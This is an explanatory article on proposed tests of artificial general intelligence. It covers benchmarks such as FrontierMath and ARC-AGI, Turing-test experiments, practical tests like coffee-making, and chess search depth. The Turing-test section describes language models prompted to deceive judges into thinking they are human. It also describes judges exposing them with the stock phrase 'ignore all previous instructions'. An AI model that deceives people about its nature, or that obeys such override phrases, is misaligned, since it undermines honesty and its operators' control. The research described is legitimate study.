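# Proposed tests of artificial general intelligence: look-ahead, games, speed and what they measure

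## What would a test of general intelligence have to show?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can match people across most or all cognitive tasks, including tasks its builders never had in mind. Researchers usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is competent only at the tasks its designers built or trained it for, such as playing chess or finding tumours in X-ray images. They have proposed many tests to tell the two apart, including holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, winning at games, and predicting the course of a solution many more steps ahead than a person can. Most recent proposals are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare systems.

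The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s, partly as a criticism of the AI field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought the field had become too focused on single tasks, with the chess machine Deep Blue as a leading example, and wanted a name for the older goal of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research. She points out that work on games later helped the whole field.

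Definitions still vary. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Mitchell observes that when machines kept struggling with physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, common definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly. If she is right, a test could at most establish a profile of separate abilities.

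### Necessary, sufficient, or a sign of progress

Someone who proposes a test of AGI may be making any of three claims. The first is that passing is necessary, so a machine that fails does not have general intelligence. The second is that passing is sufficient, so a machine that passes does have it. The third is that the score measures progress, so a machine with a higher score is closer to general intelligence, even if no score is enough to show that a machine has it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

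*FrontierMath Tier 4* is a set of research-level mathematics problems that, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, which produced it, can take experts weeks to solve. Nearly everybody would score zero on it, yet nearly everybody has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, so an AI doesn't need to pass it to match an ordinary person. An AI would need to pass it only if AGI means matching the best specialists in every field.

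Sufficiency is a much stronger claim. People often make it without noticing when they say that a task requires general intelligence, because this implies that success at the task proves general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter took that view of chess in 1979, as Roitblat recounts in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). Programmers then reduced chess to a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, and the programs that won were narrow.

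The difference between progress toward AGI and sufficient evidence of it became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on the release as the moment AGI arrived. Astra had just set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that the foundation was not calling it AGI, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

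Even a claim of progress assumes that machines can approach general intelligence by degrees. Roitblat doubts this. Work may stall until someone makes a discovery and then advance suddenly, and a method that raises scores for years may turn out to be a dead end. In that case, scores would still rank systems against each other, but they would not show how far the best one was from general intelligence.

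### The pocket calculator

Roitblat uses a pocket calculator as a counterexample to tests of general intelligence that count solved problems. The whole numbers below ten billion form 10^20 ordered pairs, and a calculator with a wide enough display adds every pair correctly. An examiner could draw a million of these additions at random, and the calculator would score 100%, faster and more accurately than any person. It could do this with no ability outside arithmetic, so the examiner would learn only that it can add.

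Roitblat concludes that a system's generality depends on how many types of problem it can solve. He stresses the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess or addition, has a definite starting state, a set of permitted moves, and a way to check whether a proposed solution is right. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these, and much of the work of solving it is deciding what the problem is. His example is reducing the harm from climate change, where it is unclear whether the problem is to remove carbon, emit less of it, or build flood barriers.

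Types of problem are harder to count than problems. Addition and multiplication could count as one type or two, and nobody has settled how many types a general system must handle. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels of AGI, but Scientific American notes that it leaves open how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one.

### From success to method

Passing a test does not prove that a machine has general intelligence, because something else may have produced the pass. To argue that a machine with general intelligence would pass, and that a machine that passed must therefore have it, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares this to trying to work out who took cookies from a jar when the only evidence is that they are missing. Similarly, a perfect exam paper may come from a student who understood the subject or from one who had the answer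 key.

In one of his examples, two methods reach the same answer. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover a 64-square checkerboard after two opposite corners, which are always the same colour, have been removed. A computer can try every arrangement, though even a full board can be covered in over 12 million ways. A person may notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the cut board has 32 of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists. Both solvers answer "no" and get full marks. On a board with 100 squares a side, the colour argument still works at once, with 5,000 squares against 4,998, but exhaustive search becomes hopeless. An examiner who set only the small board could not tell which solver had the more general method.

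The fallacy objection means that passing a test can't prove general intelligence, but a pass can still be weaker evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is general by the chance that a general machine would pass, divided by the chance that a machine without general intelligence would pass. Suppose every general machine passes. If special-purpose programs pass nine times in ten, a pass raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.1, but if they pass one time in a hundred, it raises the odds by a factor of 100. The value of a test therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to pass without general intelligence, which can change suddenly when somebody invents a shortcut.

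Roitblat draws the stronger conclusion that no set of benchmarks, each with specific problems and known answers, could demonstrate generality. An obvious objection is that people also show their intelligence through a finite number of performances, and we still call them intelligent. He would answer that when a person takes an intelligence test, we already assume that human intelligence is producing the answers, and the test only estimates how much of it there is, whereas for a machine that assumption is what is in dispute.

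Others deliberately set aside the question of method. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the DeepMind proposal, told Scientific American that her group chose to grade what systems can do, while granting that how they do it raises "important scientific questions". For many purposes this is enough. Roitblat agrees that if the aim is to find cancer in radiographs, nobody much cares whether the program works as a radiologist does. The disagreement starts when a score is used to predict performance on tasks that were not on the test. A claim that a system has AGI is by definition a claim about such tasks, so it is hard to support without evidence about method, or at least about how performance holds up when the task changes.

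### Construct validity, contamination and saturation

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Tests designed for people can lose this validity when machines take them. Vocabulary size is a reasonable, if culturally biased, clue to a child's intelligence, but Roitblat objects that designers fix a language model's vocabulary. Mitchell similarly objects that the bar exam and the SAT, the American college admission test, do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

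Tests written for machines can also be passed without the ability they are meant to measure. The Winogrande challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense is supposed to resolve. In an older example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. A reader with common sense picks the councilmen in the first case and the demonstrators in the second. But a program might get both right because "feared" turns up more often near "councilmen" and "advocated" near "demonstrators". At least ten models have scored above 85%, but Roitblat argues that we can't tell from the scores which of them, if any, used common sense.

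Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Once a benchmark is public, later models are likely to train on it, and a high score may then reflect memory. The standard defence is to keep the problems private, as Epoch AI does with all but two of those in FrontierMath's Tier 4. This protection is incomplete because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant on so few problems.

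A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. This has happened repeatedly in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a grade-school test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, and that by 2023 the company's top model could do the test easily. When Epoch AI released the first FrontierMath problems in November 2024, leading models scored over 90% on the older benchmarks GSM-8K and MATH, but none solved more than 2% of the new problems. An even harder set, Tier 4, followed in July 2025.

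The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch is known only from secondary sources. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), puts it at about 5%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting question that opened on the day of the announcement, lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 6.25%, or three of 48 problems. The record then rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro, 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*), and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro.

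The end point is better documented. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 97.6%, which is 40 out of 41 problems. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, traces that figure to a run Epoch AI itself began on 30 August. Soon afterwards, Astra solved the only problem that no AI had ever solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The earliest and latest scores are not directly comparable, because both the problems and the test conditions changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Errors in those 19 problems may have unfairly lowered earlier models' scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that in November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models to read and write ten times as much text while working on a problem, because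 they kept reaching the earlier limit. Neither change comes close to explaining a rise from 3 problems to 40, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

A model that saturates a test may still fail on harder problems in the same subject. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026 and required proofs that software could check line by line. Astra scored 3%. Its performance also varied by field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on programming benchmarks.

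### How the proposed tests differ

Some proposed tests use tasks with strict rules and checkable answers, such as board games, while others use tasks with neither, such as most conversation. Strict tasks are easier to score, but it is also easier to build a special-purpose program that passes them.

Proposed tests also differ in which humans the machine has to match, and "human level" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies them. OpenAI's researchers said that a bright middle-school student should get every problem on their grade-school test right. A model that scored 55% was far behind that student but nearly level with the nine-to-twelve-year-olds who took the test.

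Tests also differ in how much information the system has in advance. A chess program has the rules from the start and may have millions of past games, while other tests withhold the rules or use unpublished problems. The less a system could have been prepared for a test, the harder it is to explain a pass by memory or a purpose-built method.

Finally, systems get different amounts of help, and much of it is easy to overlook. Roitblat describes an attempt by a researcher named Kharagorgiev on the Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must say what one group of six drawings shares and a second group of six lacks. Kharagorgiev turned this into a choice between two images, and first trained his network on a million pictures composed of 24 basic shapes. The network did passably, but Kharagorgiev had done most of the thinking. With current models, the help often comes from the harness,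 the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and 99.9% with one that kept it, as Business Standard reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

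## Have machines passed the Turing test and the other everyday tests?

Language models have passed several versions of the Turing test since 2024, but researchers disagree about whether any of these was the test Turing described. In the other everyday tests, a machine has to make coffee, assemble furniture, earn a degree, do a job or make money. Several people who proposed these tests did not say how often, or under what conditions, a machine would have to succeed, so it is harder to tell whether one has passed.

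### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three people who communicate only in writing. A judge questions an unseen man and woman and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place, with a human as the other player, and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as before. This makes the pass mark relative, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. If men fool the judge in 30% of games, the machine must also fool the judge in 30%.

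Some later contests used a fixed pass mark that Turing never set. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000 and not part of the criterion. The organisers of a 2014 event used it as the pass mark when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed by fooling about a third of the judges. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

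The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, was stricter. It offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, but no program ever won that award.

### Language models in the three-party game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California, San Diego, began with a simpler version of the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked to a single partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. Judges in this version don't compare the partner with anyone else, so a judge who calls every partner human will pass every machine.

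Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the comparison in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

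Every language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
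| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This standard is easier to meet with fewer games, because a small study can miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to show that their judges could spot a weak imitator.

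A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, and small samples cannot explain GPT-4.5's score of 73%. The judges would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so GPT-4.5's messages must have differed from people's in ways that judges noticed and mistook for signs of a human.

Temtsin and colleagues doubt that these results show a pass, mainly because of the time limit. Turing set no limit, and a judge with five minutes to divide between two conversations can ask very little. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human and 37 in which a man imitated a woman, all without a time limit. Only one judge mistook the model for the human. But GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and Jones and Bergen's judges usually spotted its successor, GPT-4o, even in five minutes. The model's weakness may therefore explain the failure as much as the extra time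 does.

Jones and Bergen had also tested longer games, recruiting 205 more Prolific workers for 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). LLaMa took part in both experiments, and its score among Prolific workers fell from 65% with five minutes to 56% with fifteen. Temtsin and colleagues would expect a drop, although chance could account for one of this size.

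A Finnish experiment removed the limit and used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in May 2026, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They had predicted that judges would spot the model, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, this is weak evidence that they could not tell the model from a person. The researchers' figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −30% to +36% of games for right minus wrong verdicts.

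The Finnish experiment is also relevant to who deserves credit for the persona. Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but seemed less able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model a short description of their experiment and had it write its own persona prompt, with instructions to use incomplete sentences, forget details and avoid lists. The researchers added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which may have helped by removing one clue.

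Recent models pass by the 50% standard when they have a suitable prompt. Neither Jones and Bergen nor Segersven and Henttonen ran Turing's man-and-woman game for comparison. The 50% standard is easier than Turing's own only if men would fool judges in that game more than half the time, and it is harder if they would do so less often.

Researchers have also begun to make the game harder. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one author's messages to have a model imitate that author, with the author's friends and colleagues as judges. Judges chose the real author over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model and a human friend both imitated the author, judges chose the model in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version in which 17 people and 19 models all acted as both judges and respondents. Models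 still sometimes passed for human.

### What the judges asked about

The best argument for Turing's game as a test of general intelligence is that the judge may ask anything. A judge can follow up on a suspicious answer or move to a subject the machine's designers never considered, which is impossible with a fixed set of questions. Turing thought a machine would need to cope with almost any field of human endeavour.

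Judges made little use of this freedom. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by linguistic style, such as a typing error. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or used a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

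Judges' assumptions about machines could also mislead them. In Finland, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures how well a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group, and that the result depends partly on what the judges believe machines can do.

In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the more basic objection that the test rewards deception, since a machine that honestly answers "Do you have feelings?" gives itself away. The test can also reward apparent incompetence. Temtsin and colleagues note that the prompt in the 2024 experiment described GPT-4 as "pretty bad at math". A model that solved a hard equation in a second would have shown more ability but probably lost. Jones himself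 calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen now describes it as a measure of humanlikeness.

Segersven and Henttonen reply that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. People from outside a community rarely pass as members until they have spent a long time in it. In an earlier Finnish experiment with rock climbers, a model used the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. So a pass before expert judges is evidence of real knowledge of their subject. It is much weaker evidence of the ability to plan or learn a new skill, because judges rarely ask for either in a short chat.

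### Coffee, furniture and a university degree

The coffee test comes from a 2007 prediction by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, and his colleagues turned the prediction into a test. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives their wording, in which the robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including "figuring out what the buttons do" and finding the coffee in the cabinet.

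Much of the test's difficulty comes from the unfamiliar house. In January 2024 Figure AI showed its humanoid robot Figure 01 operating a Keurig coffee machine after training on video demonstrations. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described ELLMER, a system that let a robotic arm interpret a spoken request, examine its surroundings and make coffee while adjusting to unexpected obstacles. The Edinburgh arm came closer to the test because it did not simply repeat a fixed sequence of movements. But neither demonstration involved a robot entering a stranger's house, finding the kitchen and searching the cupboards.

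Goertzel's wording also sets no pass mark. A robot might succeed in one house because the coffee machine happened to resemble one from its training, so a serious version would need many houses and a required success rate. Even then, a company could build a robot only for kitchens and train it in thousands of them. Passing would be a real achievement, but it would show only that the robot could handle new kitchens.

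The flat-pack furniture test, in which an AI controlling a robot must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture after seeing its parts and instructions, has a similar history. In 2013, robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assembled an IKEA Lack table in ten minutes without human help, working out the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts. Charles Ortiz, an AI researcher at the speech-recognition company Nuance, later proposed a broader test in which a robot would follow spoken, written and illustrated instructions, solve open-ended problems with toy blocks, such as attaching a garage to a house, and then explain what it had done. Ortiz thought this test essentially impossible to game. The added tasks do make a narrow solution harder, since the MIT robots could not have attempted most of them.

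Goertzel's robot college student must enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans", and get a degree. The pass mark is clear because the university sets it. The requirement to take classes matters because a language model could do well in many examinations without attending any. A student has to learn new material over several years, follow changing instructions and often work with other people, so the test covers learning as well as knowledge. It does not specify which degree the robot should take, though, and laboratory work in chemistry would demand far more of a robot than written work in mathematics.

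### Jobs and money

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an employment test. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote his reasoning in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Nilsson claimed that if machines reached human-level intelligence, most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. But automating those tasks would not prove that machines had reached human-level intelligence, because engineers could in principle automate a thousand jobs with a thousand separate programs, none of which could do a second job.

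Nilsson saw this problem and called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of those jobs. Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it to insurance or call-centre work. The researchers compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. They think a general system should take up new work without reprogramming.

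A machine passes Nilsson's test if it can automate economically important jobs. He did not require employers to actually replace anyone, partly because many present jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests listing such jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. No single person could pass them all, so a machine that did would have exceeded any individual human.

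In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests machines on 240 freelance projects that somebody has already paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version. When the index was released, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a baseline for later measurements and not an estimate of what they can do in late 2026. The projects are also self-contained, while most jobs include meetings, changing priorities and responsibility for earlier mistakes.

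Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million. This could require market research, negotiation and months of planning, and nobody has to judge the quality of the work. But a machine could pass by luck. A gambler making fair bets has up to a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before going broke. If a generally intelligent machine always succeeded, one success would multiply the odds that a machine is generally intelligent, rather than a lucky gambler, by only about ten. Two successes in separate trials would multiply them by about a hundred. Passing also shouldn't be a requirement for general intelligence, since most people would fail.

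Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposed the Turing-AGI test in January 2026. As Ng (2026) describes it in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a judge designs several days of work that a remote employee could do with a computer, a web browser and video-call software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

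Ng's test keeps the most useful feature of Turing's, which is that the judge can choose any task and does not reveal it in advance. The machine does not have to pass as human, so it gains nothing from making typing errors. The test also measures learning on the job, which a short conversation does not. But each trial covers only one occupation, and a company could pass the call-centre version with a very good call-centre program. To support a claim of generality, judges would have to test the same system on many unrelated jobs. Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because he thinks companies have been setting too low a standard for AGI.

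### Four tests at once

One way to exclude narrow systems is to require the same machine to pass several different tests. The forecasting site Metaculus does this in its question about when "weakly general AI" will arrive. A single system must pass the kind of Turing test required for the Loebner silver medal and score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like the one about the city councilmen. It must also reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on an SAT mathematics paper and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. The system must be unified enough to explain its answers in one test or describe what it is doing in another.

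Machines have progressed unevenly on the four parts of this test. In a 2016 competition with 60 Winograd schemas, the best of four systems got 58% right, well short of the organisers' 90% threshold. Models have since come close to that threshold or passed it on similar sentences, though Roitblat's objection that word associations may be enough still applies. School mathematics is now easy for leading models, but Metaculus also requires that the system has trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, and outsiders can rarely check what a company's model has trained on. The Turing component has no official examiner now that the Loebner Prize has ended, and GPT-4.5's results would satisfy some judges and not others. Montezuma's Revenge requires exploration with very few rewards along the way, a skill that the other three parts don't test.

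Requiring one system to pass all four parts is the test's main protection against narrow shortcuts. If a narrow system had a one-in-ten chance of passing each part by a shortcut, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four only once in 10,000 attempts. This calculation fails if engineers know the four tasks in advance, because they could build a specialist program for each and put all four behind one interface. MIRI calls such a system a "Kludge AI", which would do well at the tasks its builders had included and badly at most others. Requiring explanations makes such a system harder to build, but engineers can still design for the four tasks if the list is published.

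### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In early 2026 four academics argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI systems are generally intelligent. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing experiments). *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out their case and readers' objections to it.

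Chen and his co-authors accept that general intelligence has no exact threshold. They start from clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates". They think we should judge machines the same way. Language models converse as well as people do and perform at expert level in many subjects, which is more evidence than we ask of an ordinary person.

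They also reject several supposed requirements for intelligence. They argue that it does not require independent goals, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. They also argue that it does not require a capable body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. If they are right, a machine could have general intelligence and fail the coffee test. The philosopher Daniel Story objects that they define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then set aside tasks that involve controlling a body. Whether that is inconsistent depends on how much of making coffee is cognitive. Finding the filter papers plausibly counts as a cognitive task, but keeping a steady grip may not.

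Another dispute is about learning, because models need vastly more text than a child hears. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a fair point about chess, where the skill is complete when we measure it. It is less convincing for general intelligence, because someone who has to do an unfamiliar job needs to learn it in a reasonable time. Ng's test would reveal differences in learning speed that a test of finished skills would miss.

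The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. He imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible sequence of messages. It would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be absurdly large: if a judge sent only four messages and chose each from a million possibilities, it would need 10^24 entries for the last reply alone. Maudlin thinks the size is irrelevant, because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

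This succeeds as a point about definitions. It is less effective against the argument from evidence made by Chen and his co-authors, because a table that nobody can build cannot be the reason an actual machine passed. Maudlin adds that language models show how an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

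His other argument, which does not depend on the table, is that the same answer can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and we have good reason to think it works much as ours does. We lack that background knowledge about a machine. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but would not be if the shop were full of convincing imitations. This gives examiners a reason to ask more of a machine than of a person, and to choose tasks that its training could not have covered.

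## How far ahead can people and chess programs look?

One proposed sign of general intelligence is the ability to predict a solution many more steps ahead than a person can. Chess gives the best evidence on how far people and machines already look ahead, because each step is a legal move that researchers can count. They usually count in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. When chess masters think aloud, the sequences of moves they describe average about five plies, though some can be much longer. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about twelve plies ahead. Databases of chess endings contain forced wins more than a thousand plies long.

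### Searching a game tree

Roitblat describes solving a well-structured problem as finding a path of moves from a starting state to a defined goal. The problem's state space consists of all its possible states and the moves that link them, and the path is called a solution trajectory. In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every second move, so a player can't settle on one path in advance and has to prepare for different replies.

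A chess program looks ahead by searching a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again. The number of branches at a position, called its branching factor, averages about 35 in chess, so there are about 35 lines of one ply, 1,225 of two plies, 1.5 million of four, and 35^12, or 3.4 × 10^18, of twelve. At 200 million positions a second, a program would need more than 500 years to reach the end of every twelve-ply line.

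Few searches reach the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. A crude one adds up the values of the pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. The program then works backwards by a rule called minimax. If it is the program's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow. If it is the opponent's turn, the position gets the lowest score, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

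Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. Suppose a program has found that move A scores +3 against the best reply. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines leads to +1. The opponent could choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than +1. The program can reject B without looking at the other 34 replies or anything that follows them.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have had to go through all the replies to B before finding that A was better. With the best possible order, a twelve-ply search needs at least 2 × 35^6 − 1 positions, or about 3.7 billion, which takes about 18 seconds at 200 million a second. The exponent is 6 rather than 12 because, to show that a plan works, the program must consider every move by the opponent but only one good answer to each. It has to do this for both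 sides, which accounts for the factor of 2. The best order isn't known in advance, but programs can estimate it from a shallower search.

Each further ply multiplies the work by 35 without pruning and by about six, the square root of 35, with ideal pruning. Even with ideal pruning, doubling a computer's speed adds only about 0.4 of a ply.

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it averaged 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match and that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies. At that speed it examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to search six plies without pruning but not seven. Pruning therefore roughly doubled its depth.

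Deep Blue also followed forcing sequences, such as series of checks and captures, well beyond twelve plies. Programs need these extensions because a search that always stops at the same depth may misjudge the final position. If the last ply is a queen taking a defended pawn, the program counts an extra pawn, although the opponent can take the queen on the next move. A single figure for a program's depth therefore summarizes lines of very different lengths.

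### What chess masters report

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move. According to Gobet's summary in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), stronger and weaker players hardly differed in how deeply they searched or how many positions they considered. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 possible continuations.

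De Groot's comparison may have hidden a real difference. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, repeat the psychologist Dennis Holding's objection that most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are already far stronger than average players. Candidate masters are about 600 points above average on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76% against them.

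Gobet repeated the experiment with one of de Groot's positions and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. They had up to 30 minutes to find the best move for White without touching the pieces. Gobet then reconstructed their search from the recordings.

| Level (Elo rating) | Mean depth in plies | Positions considered | Different first moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 |
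| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 |

Mean depth rose by about 0.6 of a ply for every 200 Elo points, a small difference that de Groot had missed. Mean depth accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves. The masters considered almost the same number of positions as the class A players, but they spread them over half as many first moves and chose better moves. The longest line in the experiment, at 23 plies, came from a class A player, while no master went beyond 14 plies.

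Chess players may not keep looking further ahead as they get stronger. Gobet cites an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to find a move in a tactical position. Masters considered an average of 52 positions to a depth of 5.1 moves, but international masters and grandmasters, who are stronger, considered only 23 positions to a depth of 3.6.

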